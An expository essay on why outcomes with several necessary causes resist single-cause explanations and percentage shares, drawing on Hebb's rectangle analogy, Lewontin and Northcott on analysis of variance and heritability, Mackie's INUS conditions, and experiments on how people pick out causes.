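# Why outcomes with several necessary causes resist single-cause explanations and percentage shares

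## The rectangle argument and the two ways a share claim can fail

Many outcomes have several causes, each of them necessary. A crop, for example, needs seed, soil and rain. People still ask which cause was the main one, or what percentage of the result it accounts for. They ask this about exam results, company profits and, lately, the progress of artificial intelligence. Scientists and philosophers disagree about when such a question has an answer. The best-known argument comes from psychology, where the causes in question are heredity and environment, and it relies on a comparison with the area of a rectangle.

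In *A Textbook of Psychology* (1958), the psychologist Donald Hebb compared asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence with asking how much a field's width contributes to its area. *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019) reprints the passage. Hebb was attacking the statement that heredity determines 80 per cent of intelligence and environment 20 per cent, which he called nonsense on its face. If it were true, he argued, a man who never had the chance to learn a language, or to learn how people behave, would still have 80 per cent of the problem-solving ability he would otherwise have had, and a good environment would produce the other 20 per cent whatever the person's heredity. Hebb took both consequences to be plainly untrue. He concluded that both variables are "of 100 per cent importance" and that they combine by multiplication rather than addition.

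Hebb's figure of 100 per cent measures a factor's importance by how much of the outcome is lost when that factor is removed. If one bricklayer lays 400 of the 1,000 bricks in a wall and a second lays the other 600, the wall would lose 40 per cent of its bricks without the first bricklayer's work and 60 per cent without the second's. These losses add up to the whole wall, so each is also a share. A field 50 metres long and 40 metres wide has an area of 2,000 square metres, and reducing either its length or its width to zero removes all of that area. Each loss is 100 per cent, and together they make 200 per cent, so they cannot be shares of the field.

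Hebb's argument against the 80/20 split works for any outcome that falls to zero, or nearly so, when one of its causes is absent. It does not need his stronger claim that intelligence is literally one quantity multiplied by another, which the passage does not establish.

Hebb had made the same comparison in 1953, but he was not the first to use it. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Robert S. Woodworth*, the American psychologist drew heredity and environment as the two axes of a rectangle in the 1929 edition of his textbook. Woodworth was arguing against an older image, a container of liquid. When two jugs are emptied into one bucket, each adds a separate amount, so someone who watched the pouring can say what percentage came from each.

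### Terms

A factor is anything whose presence or size affects the outcome, as sunlight affects the height of a tree. A necessary cause, or necessary contributor, is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred or would have been zero. A sufficient cause is one whose presence guarantees the outcome. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the car also needs an engine. Unplugging a mains lamp is sufficient to put it out but not necessary, because the bulb can also fail.

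A single-cause explanation credits an outcome to one factor and leaves out others that were also necessary. For example, someone might say "We won because of our goalkeeper" when the team also needed somebody to score. Such explanations can be reasonable. A mechanic can say a car won't start because the tank is empty, without mentioning that it also needs a working engine. A share claim attributes a percentage of an outcome to a factor: "talent was 70 per cent of her success". This sounds more careful than "it was all talent" because it leaves room for other factors, but unlike a single-cause explanation, it has to assume that success can be divided into portions and that talent supplied one of them.

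In *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the field's founders, consider someone who says the height of the oak in your yard is 80 per cent genetic. They ask what percentage of the height then came from nitrogen in the soil, from rainfall, or from the pressure of carbon dioxide in the air. Without any one of these, the tree's height would be zero. A split such as 80/20 seems somewhat plausible with only two factors, but it loses that plausibility when half a dozen necessary factors could each equally be credited with the whole height.

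### A wrong number and no number

Suppose somebody says that the first bricklayer laid 70 per cent of the wall, but the right figure is 40 per cent. Anyone can show that the claim is wrong by counting the bricks or looking up the day's records.

Suppose instead that somebody says the width accounts for 70 per cent of the field's area. Counting cannot test this claim, because every square metre has both a width and a length, and no part of the area comes from the width alone. Changing the figure to 40 per cent, or to 50 per cent because it seems fair, would not make the claim any more accurate.

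Philosophers call the second kind of failure a category error, or category mistake. It treats a thing as if it were of a kind it is not, so that a question about it has no answer rather than a wrong one. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes’ myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, gives the example of a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. His hosts have no further building to show him, because the university is the way the things he has already seen are organized. He has mistaken it for another item on the same list.

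Ryle was criticizing Descartes's picture of the mind as a second thing alongside the body, not writing about percentages, but another of his examples comes close to them. A foreigner at his first cricket match learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, then complains that he cannot see whose job it is to contribute the team spirit. Ryle answers that team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their various jobs, not another job. A scorer who claimed that team spirit's share was 40 of the runs would be making the same mistake.

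The visitor and the foreigner are beginners who have not yet learned how to use a word. Ryle was more interested in people who use their concepts well in familiar situations and go wrong only when they think abstractly. His example is a man who can talk sense about the Average Taxpayer but cannot say why he never runs into him in the street. Similarly, people who say that talent was 70 per cent of someone's success know quite well what talent and success are. Part of their trouble may come from the verb "contribute". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* recounts his view that one word can express ideas of different logical types in different contexts, and that people who overlook this become confused. We can count the bricks that a bricklayer contributes to a wall, but a rectangle's width does not contribute a separate part of the area that we could count.

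In 1938 Ryle had described such sentences as neither true nor false but nonsensical. Some later philosophers disagree with him, and there is no agreed definition of a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* starts from examples instead, such as "the number two is blue", which strikes people as odd in a way that "2 + 2 = 5" does not. Some philosophers hold that the sentence about blue has no meaning. Others think it means something but is neither true nor false, and a few think it is false and merely pointless to say. Another proposal is that such sentences take something false for granted, as "George stopped smoking" does if George never smoked.

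That last proposal suits share claims well. "The width accounts for 70 per cent of the area" presupposes that the area divides into a portion from the width and a portion from the length. A simple test for share claims is to deny them and see what follows. "The first bricklayer did not lay 70 per cent of the wall" is an ordinary true sentence, and we can go on to ask how much he did lay and get an answer. "The width does not account for 70 per cent of the area" also sounds like a correction, but asking what the right percentage is repeats the fault in the original claim. The test doesn't require taking sides among the philosophers, since even someone who considers the claim about the width simply false has to say the same of it with any other percentage.

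A share claim can't be rejected on its wording alone, because whether it makes sense also depends on what it describes. "That is green" makes sense when said of a pen but is a category mistake when said of the number two. Similarly, "80 per cent genetic" may have no meaning for the height of one oak but a definite meaning for the differences in height among the oaks in a forest.

### Whether the question is meaningless

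Hebb's comparison spread widely, and its users have drawn different conclusions from it. Tredoux quotes several of them. Robert Plomin and his co-authors, in a standard textbook on the genetics of behaviour, hold that with only one rectangle it makes no sense to ask how much its length and its width each contributed to the area. David Lykken judged it meaningless to ask whether Isaac Newton owed his genius more to his genes or to his environment. James Kalat, in a 1984 textbook, asked whether height or width is more important for the area and answered that they are obviously equally important. Kalat's answer is inconsistent with the other two views, because if the factors are equally important, the question has an answer and is not meaningless. Tredoux rejects the analogy, arguing that two equally essential factors need not be equally important.

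In the 1958 passage, Hebb asked how much the width of a rectangle contributes to its area. Alex O'Bryan-Tear, in the Cambridge University science magazine BlueSci, instead has Hebb ask which side contributes more. These are separate questions because a ranking does not require shares. For example, a judge can rank one singer above another without giving either a percentage.

O'Bryan-Tear also gives a numerical example of a share claim. A person has an IQ of 120, 20 points above average, and researchers have found that 75 per cent of the variation in IQ in the population is associated with genetic variation. This doesn't show that 15 of the 20 points came from this person's genes and 5 from books and good schooling. That split would mean that the same person, raised without those advantages, would have scored 115. But some children respond strongly to their surroundings and others hardly at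 all, so this person might have lost far more than 5 points, or none.

The example is invented, but it does show that we can't infer one child's loss from a population figure. O'Bryan-Tear also concludes that it no longer makes sense to ask which cause contributes more, and the example doesn't support that. If the sensitive child would have lost 12 points, then 5 was the wrong number, and a better one exists for that comparison.

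Cosmides and Tooby make the stronger claim that it is meaningless to ask whether genes or environment matter more in determining an individual organism, and they write that any developmental biologist knows this. It is like asking whether the engine or the petrol matters more in making a car run. They support the claim with cases in which genes and environment each depend on the other to have their effect. In the blue-headed wrasse, a fish that lives in groups of one male and many females, the largest female turns into a male when the male dies. The loss of the male triggers the change, but only in a fish whose development has evolved to respond to it.

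One can also argue that the question of whether genes or environment matter more is sound and just has a surprising answer. Someone who asks it does not know beforehand how organisms develop. Genes might have produced much the same organism in practically every environment, and then it would be fair to say that genes matter more, because a change in them would be far more likely to change the result. Or any animal born in a swamp might have grown into a frog, whatever its parents were. Observation can distinguish these possibilities, so it is hard to maintain that the question has no content. The question also has practical uses. A royal family with haemophilia needs to know whether to trace a gene or test the palace water, and being told that genes and environment are both essential does not help them decide.

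Defenders of Cosmides and Tooby can reply that this replaces the original question with a more sensible one. The new question is whether a change in the genes is likelier to alter an organism than a change in its surroundings, which concerns the effects of changes. The original question was about the importance of each to one organism as it stands. The same substitution is easy to see with the field of 50 by 40 metres. One more metre of width adds 50 square metres and one more metre of length adds only 40, so the width seems to matter more. Making either side 10 per cent longer adds 200 square metres, so now they seem to matter equally. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who asks "which matters more?" may be asking one of these questions loosely, or a further question that nothing could answer. That depends on what they would have accepted as an answer,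 and the two sides have not agreed on that.

The first step in judging a claim about a cause's share is to settle whether it concerns one outcome, the difference between two outcomes, or the spread of outcomes in a population. The next is to check whether there is good reason to name one cause, and to find out how the factors combine. It then makes sense to calculate shares, where they exist, and to look for the factor that limits the result. The dispute over whether computing power, algorithms, data or researchers drive progress in AI requires all of these steps.

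## Decide whether the question concerns one outcome, a difference or a population

Suppose the owner of a café chain says that takings at her station branch are mostly down to location. She may mean that location brought in more than half of the £400,000 the branch took last year. She may mean that location explains most of the gap between that branch and one in a side street that took £150,000 less. Or she may mean that most of the variation in takings across her 200 branches is associated with location.

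A level question is about the size of one outcome, such as the station branch's takings. A difference question is about the gap between two outcomes, and a variation question is about the spread of outcomes in a population. The owner's sentence could be an answer to any of the three, and the answers can differ. If all 200 branches were at stations, location would explain none of the variation among them, but each might still lose most of its customers if it moved to a side street.

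The ambiguity matters in court too. In the law review article *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could divide responsibility for a harm by comparing its causes. He focuses on the several meanings of "A was a more important cause of C than was B".

### Which single outcomes have shares

The best-known argument for keeping these questions apart comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), which starts with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, a count of the bricks gives each man's share. But if one man only mixes mortar for the other to use, Lewontin thinks it absurd to compare their contributions by the volume of each material. Mortar might fill a fifth of the wall, but the mixer wouldn't be responsible for a fifth of it, because without him there would be only a stack of loose bricks.

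Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. It makes no sense to say what proportion of a plant's height came from fertilizer and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height came from his genes. He thinks such a division is possible only if the causes are "utterly independent".

The philosopher Elliott Sober looked for a different explanation of why some outcomes can be divided among their causes and others can't. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 1988) begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics provides a way to tell, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, both in newtons. If gravity pulls the particle with a force of 3 newtons and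 electricity pulls it the same way with 1, gravity supplies three-quarters of the total force.

Sober contrasts this with the question of whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her environment. No law assigns a number of centimetres to her genes alone or her diet alone. But he imagines a world in which genes and environment each supply "height particles", and a person's height depends on how many she has. In that world, we could divide Jane's height into shares by counting the particles from each source. The particles would be a common currency, meaning a unit for counting each factor's own contribution, as bricks are for two bricklayers and newtons are for gravity and electricity.

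Two factors are additive when a change in one has the same effect whatever the value of the other. Sober holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing a single case among its causes, so on his view it does not explain why forces can be divided.

Lewontin's condition that the causes must be utterly independent is too strict. Suppose that Jane's genes supply 60 height particles if she eats well but only 30 if she eats badly. The effect of her genes then depends on her diet, so the two factors are not additive, but we could still count how many particles her genes actually supplied. Similarly, a bricklayer who works faster in company still lays a definite number of bricks.

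An invented example from another philosopher of science, Robert Northcott, helps to show why additivity isn't sufficient. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, gives the heights in centimetres of corn plants from three strains of seed, grown with three fertilizers:

| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
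| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

These figures are additive. Replacing Cheap seed with Expensive adds 10 centimetres whatever the fertilizer, and replacing Green with SuperGro adds 60 whatever the strain. Together, these effects account for the 70-centimetre difference between a Cheap plant grown with Green and an Expensive plant grown with SuperGro. But we can't use them to divide the Expensive plant's full 145 centimetres into shares for genes and environment, because the Cheap plant is already 75 centimetres tall, and all of that height needed both.

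Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, argues that whether two causes can be compared depends on whether at least one could have produced some of the effect without the other, not on whether they share a unit. He calls this separability. In one of his examples, a man calls his small dog just as a gust of wind blows it towards him. The call and the gust have no unit in common, but we can still compare how far each moved the dog. In another, two bolts of lightning, one more powerful than the other, strike a pool of chemicals together and start a reaction that neither could have started alone. We can measure both bolts in the same units of energy, but Northcott sees no reason to give the more powerful one more of the credit.

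This disagreement is partly about which things have to share a unit. The call and the gust each move the dog a certain number of metres, even though they are very different causes. The chemical reaction either happens or doesn't, so the energy of the two bolts doesn't measure portions of it, even though the bolts are alike. If a common currency has to be a unit for what each factor contributes to the outcome, and not just for the factors, then the dog's movement has one and the reaction doesn't. Both examples then fit the view that a single outcome needs a common currency before it can have shares.

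### What a cause contributed and what difference it made

Even when we know what a cause contributed, we may not know what difference it made. Northcott gives Sober's example of Sherlock Holmes shooting Moriarty dead when Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. Holmes's bullet alone killed Moriarty, but his decision to fire made no difference to whether Moriarty died. Likewise, a bricklayer may have laid 400 bricks in a wall that would have been just as high without him, because a replacement would have laid them. We can learn what he contributed by watching him work, but to know what difference he made, we also need to know about the replacement.

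Conversely, a cause can make a definite difference without having a separate contribution. The distance a cannonball travels depends on its speed as it leaves the barrel and on the angle of the barrel. If we ignore air resistance and keep the speed the same, raising the barrel from 15 to 45 degrees on level ground doubles the range, say from 500 metres to 1,000. The change of angle makes a difference of 500 metres, but we can't attribute 500 of the 1,000 metres to the angle and the rest to the speed, because with no speed the ball would go nowhere at either angle.

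Northcott offers a definition of causal strength that makes the comparison explicit:

strength of C = E(C, W) − E(C₀, W₀)

Here E is the size of the effect, C is the actual cause, and C₀ is whatever we imagine in its place. W and W₀ are the background conditions, which should differ only where replacing C would have changed them. Holmes's shot has full strength if C₀ is nobody shooting, but none if C₀ is Watson shooting.

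Northcott applies the definition to the corn plant that is 145 centimetres tall. Its height would have been zero in an environment where nothing grows (he suggests interstellar space), so the strength of its environment is 145 centimetres. Its height would also have been zero without genes, so the strength of its genes is 145 centimetres too. This is Hebb's verdict that both factors are 100 per cent important. But SuperGro made a difference of 45 centimetres compared with the average result of the other two fertilizers, and the Expensive seed made a difference of only 7.5 centimetres compared with the average of the other two strains.

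A claim about the difference a factor made is incomplete until we know which two cases are being compared. If only one factor differs between them, it accounts for the whole difference in outcome, but if several differ, there may be more than one way to divide that difference among those factors.

### How variation can be divided

Lewontin explains that scientists turned to the differences among plants because a plant's height can't be divided between its genes and its environment. They ask how far an individual is from the population average, and how much of that deviation is associated with its genes and how much with its environment. They usually use the analysis of variance. Variance measures spread, and is the average of individuals' squared distances from the population average.

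Take four rectangles, which combine widths of 2 and 4 with heights of 3 and 9:

| | Height 3 | Height 9 | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 2 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Width 4 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Average area | 9 | 27 | 18 |

The overall average is 18, and the four areas differ from it by 12, 6, 0 and 18. The variance is therefore (144 + 36 + 0 + 324) ÷ 4 = 126.

The narrow rectangles have an average area of 12 and the wide ones 24. Both averages are 6 away from 18, so width accounts for 6², or 36, of the variance. The short rectangles average 9 and the tall ones 27. Both are 9 away from 18, so height accounts for 81. The remaining 9 of the 126 is due to interaction, because the effect of width depends on height. If we added only the average effects of width and height, we would predict areas of 3, 15, 21 and 33 instead of the true 6, 12, 18 and 36, and each prediction would be wrong by 3.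 Width therefore accounts for 28.6 per cent of the variance, height for 64.3 per cent and interaction for 7.1 per cent.

If the heights are 3 and 3.3 instead of 3 and 9, the areas are 6, 12, 6.6 and 13.2. The same calculation then gives 97.8 per cent to width, 2.0 per cent to height and 0.2 per cent to interaction.

The rectangle 4 wide and 3 high belongs to both populations and has an area of 12 in each, so neither 28.6 per cent nor 97.8 per cent can be the share of its area that is due to its width. Each figure correctly describes its own population.

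Lewontin calls the analysis of variance local because its result depends on which values are present and how often. A small percentage can mean that a factor has little effect, or just that it hardly varies. Height has as much effect on area in the second population as in the first, but it accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance in the second because its heights are nearly the same.

Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the first population, width accounts for 28.6 per cent of the variance, yet making every rectangle 4 wide gives areas of 12 and 36 and raises the variance from 126 to 144. Making every rectangle 2 wide gives areas of 6 and 18 and lowers the variance to 36. The result depends on which width we choose, because the same difference in height changes the area of a wide rectangle more than that of a narrow one.

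### Heritability and change

Heritability is the percentage of the variance in a trait, in a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it in people by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example in which height has a correlation of 0.95 between identical twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of 80 per cent, which is a share of the variance in height across the population, not of any one person's height. The method assumes that both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same extent and that the effects of genes add together.

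Lewontin argued that a trait can have a heritability of 100 per cent and still change completely when the environment changes. His main target was the common belief that a highly heritable trait is hard to change. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued that IQ was highly heritable, and people used such figures to claim that spending more on schools would do little for children with low scores. Lewontin replied that if heritability prevented change, nobody could ever treat inherited disorders of metabolism. Children with one such disorder, phenylketonuria, cannot properly break down a component of ordinary protein, but a special diet begun soon after birth prevents most of the resulting brain damage.

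The same is true of the rectangles. In the second population, height accounts for 2 per cent of the variance in area, but tripling every height would triple every area. The population has no rectangles that tall, so we can't work out their areas from its variance.

Lewontin recommended instead studying the norm of reaction, which is a table or graph of the trait that each genotype (an organism's particular set of genes) produces in each environment. A researcher might grow genetically identical plants at several temperatures, plot their heights as a line, and then do the same for another genotype. If the lines are parallel, the two factors are additive, and the difference between the genotypes at one temperature is the same at the others. If the lines cross, the genotype that does better in the cold does worse in the heat. An analysis of variance in a mostly cold region would then find one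 genotype consistently better and little interaction, and someone who relied on it would choose the wrong plant for a hot region.

Lewontin's real example is a graph of the survival of fruit fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C, with a line for each genotype. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most of the lines rose or fell by different amounts, and many crossed. Nobody can produce such a graph for human intelligence, because researchers can't raise the same person in a range of environments. This seriously limits his proposal, but it doesn't make heritability any better at predicting the effect of a new environment.

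High heritability can also come from the way other people behave. Lewontin describes a causal chain from genes to skin colour, to discrimination by employers, to low income. An analysis of variance would show that economic success was heritable, even though ending the discrimination would break the chain. The economist William Dickens and the philosopher James Flynn make a similar point about basketball, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Tall, athletic children are more likely to get coaching, so identical twins who grow up apart may both become good players partly because both were coached. Crediting their genes with all of the resemblance would be a mistake.

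### Variance as a measure of causal strength

Northcott argues that analysis of variance is also a poor guide to which cause is stronger, even within the population it describes. In his table of corn plants, fertilizer accounts for 97 per cent of the variance and seed for 3 per cent. A farmer who grows equal numbers of all nine combinations of seed and fertilizer might conclude that she should spend her money on fertilizer.

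But that depends on what she can buy. Suppose that for the same price she can either switch entirely to Expensive seed or give SuperGro to 40 per cent of the plants instead of a third, with the rest split equally between the other two fertilizers. The seed would raise the average height from 110 centimetres to 115 and the fertilizer only to 113, so she should buy the seed. She can't work this out from the percentages of variance, because they describe the mixture she already has.

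In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and gets 4 units per plant. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6, and a new strain would raise it to 8. She can afford only one of them, so she should choose the new strain. But the new strain in the new greenhouse would yield only 2. The average yield is therefore 5 for both strains, while it is 6 for the old greenhouse and 4 for the new one. Northcott says that an analysis of variance would identify the greenhouse as the stronger cause and so lead the farmer to replace it.

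This example is less damaging than the one about seed and fertilizer. The new greenhouse has the lower average, so even a farmer who looked only at the averages would have no reason to buy it. A full analysis would also attribute 80 per cent of the variance to interaction, which is a clear reason not to judge either factor by its average effect. Northcott admits that presumably nobody would follow the method so blindly, but answers that a good definition of causal strength shouldn't need common sense to correct it. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't show that careful researchers go wrong when they use the method.

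### The defence of heritability

Defenders of heritability can accept nearly all of the rectangle argument. Robert Plomin accepts it for a single rectangle, but replies that in a population of rectangles the variance in area "could be due entirely to length, entirely to width, or both" (quoted in Boutwell 2017, *Not Everything Is An Interaction*). If all the rectangles have the same length, for example, only their widths can explain why their areas differ.

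Boutwell, a criminologist, adds that people confuse two meanings of "interaction". In everyday use, genes and environment interact if both matter to a trait, but in statistics they interact only if the effect of one depends on the other. Statistical interactions are hard to detect, and many reported ones don't replicate. Some American studies found that the influence of genes on differences in intelligence depended on how well off the family was, but a large review found little evidence of this in other countries.

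The rectangles give both sides some support. A rectangle's area is always its width times its height, yet interaction accounts for just 7.1 per cent of the variance in the first population and 0.2 per cent in the second. So, as defenders say, nearly all the variance can be divided between factors even when they depend on each other completely for their effect. But a small interaction in one population doesn't show that the factors are additive in general. Lewontin warned that studies covering a narrow range of environments would usually underestimate interaction, and the second population shows how large the underestimate can be.

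The philosopher Neven Sesardic has given the fullest reply to Lewontin. Sesardic (1993), in *Heritability and Causality*, argues that critics have greatly exaggerated the difficulties. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, assesses four of his claims:

- **A local result can still be causal.** Oftedal finds this convincing. If a difference in genes makes a difference to a trait under present conditions, it is a cause under those conditions, even if it would not be one elsewhere. Scientists often identify causes this way. Pressing a key moves a cursor on a screen, although it would not do so if the computer had different software.
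- **Results carry over to similar environments.** Oftedal is doubtful, because it is hard to know which environments are similar in the ways that matter. Two families with the same income may differ a great deal in what affects a child's IQ.
- **Additivity is fairly common.** She thinks Sesardic has little evidence for this and is mainly asking his opponents to prove the contrary. Experiments on simple traits in plants and animals often find that genes and environment are not additive, but nobody knows whether the same is true of human behaviour.
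- **Heritability is useful in research.** She agrees that it can be. In cancer research, for example, it can help scientists decide which causes to investigate further, and they don't need a figure that holds everywhere.

Oftedal concludes that Lewontin was right about the limits of heritability but wrong to call it useless. More recently, Egeland has argued that a heritability above zero makes it more probable that genetic differences are among the causes of differences in a trait. This modest claim is compatible with Lewontin's warning about changing the environment. Moore and Shenk (2016), however, argue in *The heritability fallacy* that we already know genes influence every human trait, so measures of heritability are of little value except in very rare cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology also think heritability has very limited uses.

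Even Lewontin accepted that an analysis of variance could help predict the results of selection, provided it separated the additive effects of genes from their other effects. Breeders use it for this. If additive genetic effects account for 30 per cent of a trait's variance in a herd, and a farmer breeds from cows and bulls that average 10 units above the herd's mean, he can expect their offspring to average about 3 units above it. The percentage is the right figure for his question because he is asking about variation in his own herd, under conditions he intends to keep much the same.

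## Check whether naming one cause is justified

If you strike one of two matches from the same box and leave the other on the table, only the struck one lights. Both were dry, had the same chemicals on their heads and had oxygen around them, so the striking explains why only one lit. Naming that one cause is justified, even though the outcome needed several.

A contrastive explanation works because it tells us why one thing happened rather than an alternative, which philosophers call the contrast. Oxygen was as necessary for the flame as striking was, but it was present for both the struck match and the unstruck one, so it can't explain why only one lit. If we instead strike one match in air and another in nitrogen, only the match in air lights. Oxygen explains that difference because both matches were struck.

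The two explanations are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Neither shows what share of the flame a factor produced, since the difference a factor makes is not the same as the amount it contributes.

No two situations differ in only one respect, so a contrastive explanation relies on knowledge from outside the two cases to tell which differences are relevant. For example, one match may have lain nearer the edge of the box, but we know from other matches that position in the box doesn't affect whether they light. We have much less knowledge of this kind about a war or a company's one good year than about matches.

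### The unstated contrast

People often leave out the contrast, so the same question can have different answers. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, borrows from Michael Scriven the example "What caused this man's skin cancer?" Someone may want to know why the man developed cancer now when he had not before, and the answer may be a dose of radiation. But a doctor may want to know why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Radiation can't explain that difference, because all of them received it. The cause must be something about this man, perhaps a feature of his constitution that nobody has yet identified.

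Mackie calls the whole range of cases being compared the causal field. When we ask why the cancer developed now, the field is this man's life. When we ask why he developed it and others didn't, the field is all the exposed men. A cause has to distinguish cases where the effect occurs from cases where it doesn't, so nothing present throughout the field can be the cause. Two people using different fields can therefore name different causes of the same cancer and both be right.

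### The whole cause and Mackie's house fire

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), held that the cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions. He thought that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to single out one condition as the cause and call the others mere conditions, as people commonly do. The legal scholar Andrew Summers quotes this objection in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018).

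Mill is right if we consider only the match that lit. Its flame needed the striking, the oxygen and the dry match head, and nothing about the flame makes one of them the real cause. But his full list is a poor answer to someone who asks why this match lit and another didn't, because nearly everything on the list is true of both matches.

Mackie tried to explain what people get right when they name one cause. In his main example, experts investigate a house fire and conclude that an electrical short circuit caused it. They know a short circuit isn't necessary for a house fire, since an overturned oil stove could also start one. They also know it isn't sufficient, since this fire needed flammable material nearby, and an automatic sprinkler in the right spot would have prevented it.

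Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a suitable sprinkler. Together they were enough for a fire, but any two without the third were not. Other combinations would also have been enough, such as an overturned stove (D), a rug beside it (E) and nobody at home to put the fire out (F). The house catches fire if, and only if, at least one such combination is complete:

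(A and B and C) or (D and E and F) or …

Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a combination that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. In this report's terms, it was a necessary contributor to this fire, although other fires can start without a short circuit.

The experts' conclusion also implies that the short circuit happened, that B and C were present, and that no other sufficient combination was complete. Anyone who disagrees has to challenge one of these points, for example by showing that the stove had overturned as well.

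Sometimes two combinations are complete at once. In one of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same straw. Either would have been enough to start the fire, and Mackie observes that we would hesitate to say that either one caused it. But we can sometimes find a single cause further back. In another of his examples, a cricket team's wicketkeeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The team would have lost because of either his missing innings or the dropped catch, so neither was necessary, but the injury led to both, and without it the team would have won.

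In the house fire, the short circuit and the flammable material are both INUS conditions, so both qualify as causes under Mackie's definition, which gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice depends on the causal field. The experts wanted to know why this house caught fire on this occasion and not on others. If curtains had hung beside the socket for ten years, they were part of the background, and the short circuit was the change that explains the fire. But if the socket had sparked harmlessly for ten years and the owner hung curtains beside it that morning, the curtains explain why the fire happened that day.

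Mackie admits that it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field. But once we have chosen the comparison, the answer isn't arbitrary, because we can use evidence to find out whether the sparks or the curtains were new.

### What law and common sense pick out

Judges regularly have to decide whether a defendant caused an accident, even though many things may have been necessary for it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges choose causes much as ordinary people do, by looking for abnormal conditions and giving special weight to free and deliberate human acts.

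Hardly anyone says that oxygen caused a house fire, but it would be sensible to say so of a fire in a laboratory that takes special precautions to keep oxygen out. According to Summers, Hart and Honoré thought that the abnormal condition makes the difference between an accident and things going on as usual. Their principle is therefore a form of contrastive explanation that compares what happened with the ordinary course of events. What counts as ordinary depends partly on custom, so an absence can be a cause. For example, a driver's failure to use lights in the dark can be the cause of a crash, because drivers normally use them.

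Hart and Honoré used a forest fire to show how a deliberate act affects which cause we name. Someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to go out, a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They thought we would call the second person the cause, but would name the person who threw the cigarette if a light breeze had revived the flames instead.

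Summers describes an experiment by McClure and colleagues in which participants gave more causal importance to a person who started a fire than to lightning that started one. Lightning is also abnormal, so the fact that a breeze is more usual than a stranger with petrol may not fully explain why people name the stranger as the cause. Later studies found that people favoured human acts even when the act and the natural event were equally likely to produce the effect.

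One reason people name a single cause may be that they often want to know who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes choosing the condition that best explains an outcome from attributing responsibility for it to somebody. Lightning, for example, can explain a fire but can't be held responsible for it. Someone who names a deliberate act as the cause may therefore be telling us who should answer for the result, which doesn't imply that the other conditions mattered less.

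Many legal scholars reject Hart and Honoré's theory. Jane Stapleton calls judges' appeals to common sense an "empty slogan", and critics objected that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own sense of how people talk. The philosopher Peter Lipton agreed that understanding the ordinary idea of a cause better would help to explain the law, but he found their account of that idea unacceptable as it stood. Summers replies that experiments now support both of Hart and Honoré's principles, though he thinks the one about abnormality needs refining. Even if people do reason this way, it doesn't follow that courts should. Hart and Honoré accepted that we might not want these habits of thought to govern legal responsibility once we understood them.

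### How people choose a cause in experiments

In the best-known experiment, Knobe and Fraser (2008, *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*) told participants about a university department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

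Participants rated how far each person caused the problem, on a scale from −3 ("not at all") to +3 ("fully"). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. There were only 18 participants, but many later studies have found the same pattern. When researchers changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, people were less inclined to say the professor caused the problem.

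Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested whether breaking a rule always has this effect. In one of their four stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. For some participants the detector needed two people in the room, and for others one was enough. Billy was either meant to be there or breaking a rule. The researchers analysed answers from 426 people, who rated their agreement that Billy caused the outcome from 1 to 7. These are the averages across the four stories:

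| | Billy followed the rule | Billy broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both people needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Either person enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |

Breaking the rule made Billy seem more of a cause when both people were needed, but less of one when either was enough. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, with 370 people, that used unlikely events instead of rule-breaking. The unlikely event scored higher than the likely one when both causes were needed (5.58 vs. 4.58), but lower when either was enough (3.89 vs. 4.67).

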